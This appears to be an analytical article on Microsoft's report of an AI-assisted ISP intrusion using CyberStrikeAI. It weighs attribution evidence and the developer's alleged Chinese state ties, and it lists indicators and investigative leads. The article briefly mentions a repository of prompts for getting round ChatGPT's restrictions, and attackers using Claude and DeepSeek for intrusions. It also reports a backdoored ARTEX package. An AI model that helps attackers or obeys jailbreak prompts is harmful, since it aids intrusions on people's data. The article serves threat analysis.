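Several titles and summaries make these mistakes easy. The title of Maniath and Jasmin's post pairs plural "threat actors" with a single "AI-assisted framework", although Microsoft identified the framework in only one case. Industrial Cyber Brief groups the ISP and the rail provider in its headline and labels the item "CyberStrikeAI". Its text is more careful and says that Microsoft *suspects* the other seven involved similar tools. 商傳媒's *微軟示警AI輔助網攻發威 駭客7分鐘滲透電信商用戶個資* (2026), a Chinese-language report, says only that Microsoft detected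 similar methods in the seven. Geller distinguishes the cases most clearly, naming CyberStrikeAI for the ISP attack and calling the rest "likely AI-enabled".

The website *AI Hacking Incidents*, which tracks published reports of attacks involving AI, grades cases like these by the strength of the evidence that AI was used. It grades a case "confirmed" when, for example, the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. A case is "strong" when a credible security company infers AI use from traces such as model-written code, and "suspected" when the evidence is thinner. By 17 November, two weeks before Microsoft's post, the site had graded 146 of its 289 incidents as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected.

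On the published evidence, the seven intrusions would probably receive a grade of "strong" at best, because Microsoft inferred the use of AI from labels, style and speed. The grades cover only whether an attacker used AI, so even a higher grade would not show that any of the seven involved CyberStrikeAI.

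## What is known about the operators

Microsoft has published little about who was behind the ISP intrusion. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft describes a threat actor who controlled the CyberStrikeAI instance, used it in the attack on the ISP and later replaced the console with Hounded. "Threat actor" is a standard security term for whoever carries out an attack, whether an individual or a group such as a military unit. ThreatRoundup calls the operator unnamed and "not attributed to any tracked actor".

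The coverage doesn't mention even a temporary Microsoft "Storm" label for this operator. Microsoft may not have enough evidence to tell this operator's work apart from other people's, or it may know more than it has published.

### What the coverage does not report

The coverage doesn't identify the operator's country or how many people were involved. The amount of work is no longer a good guide to the number of people. In the FortiGate case, AWS writes that the volume and variety of the attacker's custom tools would normally indicate a well-resourced development team, but it attributes them to one person or a very small group using AI. The overlapping work at the ISP could likewise lead an investigator to overestimate the number of people involved.

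Speed and skill are also weaker evidence of who is behind an attack than they used to be. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, writes that AI has removed the skill advantage that once set state-sponsored hackers apart. The attackers in Anthropic's report include a Russian-aligned espionage operation with more than 20 target organisations and Chinese undergraduates who ran what Otto calls an "exploit foundry". In a November warning quoted by The Hacker News, Italy's national incident response team said that AI agents give even attackers "with little structure" an effectiveness that once depended on skilled people.

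ThreatRoundup gives the intruder's objective as data and access, which leaves the motive unclear. Connection locations and equipment identifiers could help a spy find a particular person or help a criminal impersonate the ISP in calls to its customers. The coverage mentions no ransom demand or attempt to sell the records.

Amazon suspected that the FortiGate attacker had a financial motive because the attacker hit targets indiscriminately and had little skill. The attacker also went after backup servers, which ransomware gangs often destroy before they demand payment. No comparable evidence has been published about the ISP intruder. The domain name internet-money[.]xyz is weak evidence of a financial motive because an operator can register almost any name.

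The coverage doesn't name the AI model the operator used. CyberStrikeAI works with several, according to Veloso. Knowing which one was used would probably not reveal much about the operator. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that the FortiGate attacker, a suspected Russian speaker, used both Anthropic's Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one.

### The developer's ties to the Chinese government

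The claim of a Chinese government connection comes from Team Cymru's assessment of Ed1s0nZ, CyberStrikeAI's China-based developer. Team Cymru cites the developer's submission to a Knownsec project and an award from a vulnerability database, both of which it found through GitHub.

On 19 December 2025, about six weeks after CyberStrikeAI's first code appeared, Ed1s0nZ submitted the platform to the Starlink Project. Knownsec 404, a research team at the Chinese security company Knownsec, runs the project, which is a collection of open-source security tools.

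There is good reason to think Knownsec works for the Chinese state. More than 12,000 of its internal files leaked in late 2025, and DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* concludes from them that the company is an offensive intelligence contractor for China's security and military agencies. KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* names the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as a client. Team Cymru names the army and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. Resecurity reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson was unaware of any breach at Knownsec.

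But Knownsec is also a major commercial company. RUSI, a British defence think tank, lists it among the firms leading Chinese cybersecurity by the mid-2010s. A developer who wanted Chinese security researchers to try a new tool would have an ordinary reason to submit it to Starlink. Team Cymru reports no payment, contract or joint work between Ed1s0nZ and Knownsec, so the submission is weak evidence of a government tie.

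The award is somewhat stronger evidence. On 5 January 2026, Ed1s0nZ added a "Level 2 Contribution Award (Individual)" from the CNNVD's 2024 reward programme to the GitHub profile. The MSS oversees the CNNVD, which is one of China's two national vulnerability databases. Team Cymru argues that the programme exists to let the Chinese government collect flaws before anyone publishes them. The Hacker News also cites an earlier finding by the security company Recorded Future that the CNNVD takes longer to publish serious flaws than minor ones. Such a delay would give the MSS time to use the serious flaws.

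If the profile entry was true, an MSS-supervised body had accepted and rewarded something from Ed1s0nZ. The award was for 2024, before CyberStrikeAI's first code appeared, so it was presumably for other work. Reporting flaws to a government programme also doesn't make someone a government hacker. Researchers in the United States routinely report flaws to CISA, although CISA, unlike the MSS, is not an intelligence service.

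Ed1s0nZ later removed the award from the profile. Team Cymru first describes this as "potentially" an effort to cover up the tie, but at the end of the same post says the removal points to "an active effort to obscure these state ties". The removal suggests that Ed1s0nZ no longer wanted visitors to see the award, but a developer with a growing number of foreign users might want that without having a secret to protect. Someone with a covert government role would also have been unwise to advertise the award at all.

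The Hacker News lists other projects on the same account, including a ransomware program and a set of prompts for getting around ChatGPT's restrictions. Ed1s0nZ says everything there is "purely for research and learning". The projects show an interest in attack tools, which many penetration testers share, but they aren't evidence of government work.

The evidence supports the claim that Ed1s0nZ has had contact with organisations that serve or belong to the Chinese state. It doesn't show that the government employed Ed1s0nZ, paid for CyberStrikeAI or directed its development.

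### From the developer to the intruder

To get from Ed1s0nZ to the ISP intrusion, the argument for a Chinese government role has to go roughly like this:

1. Ed1s0nZ has ties to the Chinese government.
2. Ed1s0nZ wrote CyberStrikeAI.
3. The operator in the ISP case used CyberStrikeAI.
4. Therefore, the Chinese government was probably involved in the ISP intrusion.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the first three statements are true, because the coverage reports no connection between the developer and the operator. Anyone could download CyberStrikeAI for about a year, so the developer's ties are not the strong lead they would be if Ed1s0nZ had kept it private and given it to five people.

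Team Cymru found 21 CyberStrikeAI servers, but the coverage describes the user of only one, the server at 212.11.64[.]250 in the FortiGate case. Amazon concluded that this attacker spoke Russian because the files on the attacker's infrastructure included extensive notes in that language. It also said the attacker was not known to be associated with any state-backed group. Team Cymru began looking into CyberStrikeAI because of this Russian-speaking attacker's server, and that led to the research on Ed1s0nZ's Chinese ties.

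ARTEX has a similar history. Its developer, who publishes as Autumn-27, is also Chinese. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), the developer denied in October having anything to do with the attacks. A developer might say this even if it were false. But Microsoft lists two North Korean groups among ARTEX's users, and looking into Autumn-27's background would not identify them.

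The first half of Fadda's 4 December headline is about the ISP, and the second half calls CyberStrikeAI "l'arma IA con legami col governo cinese" ("the AI weapon with ties to the Chinese government"). The ties are the developer's, but a reader who sees only the headline could easily conclude that China was behind the breach.

The headline describes the weapon, not the attacker, as having the ties. Fadda's summary is more precise, but its statement that the developer "has ties to the Chinese MSS" is stronger than Team Cymru's assessment. Team Cymru had assessed that the developer had some ties to the government, based on dealings with organisations connected to the MSS. The same description of CyberStrikeAI could have appeared in a headline about the FortiGate attacks, where it would have suggested the wrong country.

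### Reasons to suspect a Chinese-speaking operator

Kaspersky thought that the attackers who used CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions probably spoke Chinese. Besides the server restarts during business hours, the clues Zorz reports are Chinese-language comments in the scripts and the use of dnslog[.]cn, a Chinese service that testers use to check whether a target machine has tried to contact an outside server. Kaspersky did not connect the attackers to a known group. Zorz's headline calls both this campaign and VAPOR PANDA's "Chinese-linked", although Chinese speakers do not necessarily work for the Chinese government.

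The operator in the ISP case later switched to a version of ARTEX, a framework with several other users whose links to China are firmer. CrowdStrike thinks ARTEX is becoming more popular among China-linked groups, and cites VAPOR PANDA and Storm-0940.

The choice of an ISP also fits the past targets of VAPOR PANDA, which included telecommunications companies, and of Salt Typhoon, which is best known for breaking into American telephone and internet companies. Salt Typhoon is on Microsoft's list of ARTEX users. But ISPs also attract criminals because they hold personal details on many people.

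Team Cymru located nine of the 21 servers in mainland China, six in Singapore and one in Hong Kong. It says one would expect this of a tool by a Chinese-speaking developer, since most early users would have been people who could read the same forums and documentation. Many of these users were probably testers or students.

A server's location is also only a rough guide to where its user lives. Two of the six servers in Singapore belonged to DigitalOcean, an American company that rents servers to customers in many countries. The nine servers in mainland China were with Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and China Telecom. Their users were more likely to be in China, because cloud companies there normally require customers to prove their identity, which would have given an attacker who wanted to stay anonymous a reason to rent elsewhere.

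Neither of the two addresses Microsoft published for the ISP case is on Team Cymru's list, which ends in February. The coverage doesn't give either server's location.

### How far the odds move

An example with invented figures shows how much these considerations can contribute. Suppose 1,000 intruders attack ISPs in a year, and 250 of them speak Chinese. If 6% of the Chinese speakers and 2% of the others use CyberStrikeAI, each group has 15 users. Learning that an intruder used CyberStrikeAI would then raise the chance that they speak Chinese from 25% to 50%.

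Suppose also that a third of the Chinese speakers work for the Chinese government, whichever tool they use. The chance that a government employee or contractor was responsible would rise from about 8% to about 17%, so the culprit would still probably be someone else. Even the five government attackers in the example might work for five different agencies.

The real figures are unknown, and the effect could be larger or smaller. Counting the server locations and the other Chinese-speaking users as two independent clues would be a mistake, because both may simply reflect Chinese speakers' early adoption of CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru predicted that Chinese state-sponsored groups might well adopt the tool. That prediction is reasonable, but it isn't enough to identify the user of one particular server.

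### Evidence that could identify the operators

The company that rents out 2.26.80[.]51 may have the customer's name, payment details and the IP addresses from which the customer logged in. Police can often obtain such records. Attackers frequently give false names and pay in cryptocurrency, but a single login from home can still identify them. The records could also show whether the same customer kept the server throughout the change from CyberStrikeAI to Hounded.

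The registrar of internet-money[.]xyz, the company that sold the domain, may hold similar information. Public records for a domain usually don't show who owns it, but older records can show where the domain pointed before and which other domains shared its server. If one of those servers or domains had appeared in an attack by a known group, investigators would have a lead, like the shared staging server in Symantec's retailer case.

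NetFlow data might show who connected to the console. The records would include the ISP's machines and the address from which the operator opened the console. That address might belong to a commercial service that hides its users' locations, in which case investigators would then have to trace who had connected to that service.

Console logs could show the operator's language, working hours and other targets. Language is useful evidence but easy to overrate, because a few comments in Chinese could come from copied code, and an operator who wanted to mislead investigators could have a language model translate every instruction. The extensive Russian notes in the FortiGate case are harder to dismiss. Working hours can suggest a time zone, but China has the same one as Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and part of Australia.

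If the operator used a commercial AI service, the provider may also have the operator's account details. Providers can sometimes find attackers among their customers, since Anthropic's September report describes operations the company had disrupted.

Outsiders may also be able to control an operator's server. YAC News reports that someone hid a backdoor in a ready-made package of ARTEX, giving outsiders control of any computer that ran the package. The package had about 9,000 downloads, and 62 ARTEX installations visible on the internet were running it in early November. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. The coverage doesn't connect the package with Hounded, but anyone who examined the operator's server after the change of console would need to rule out a second user.
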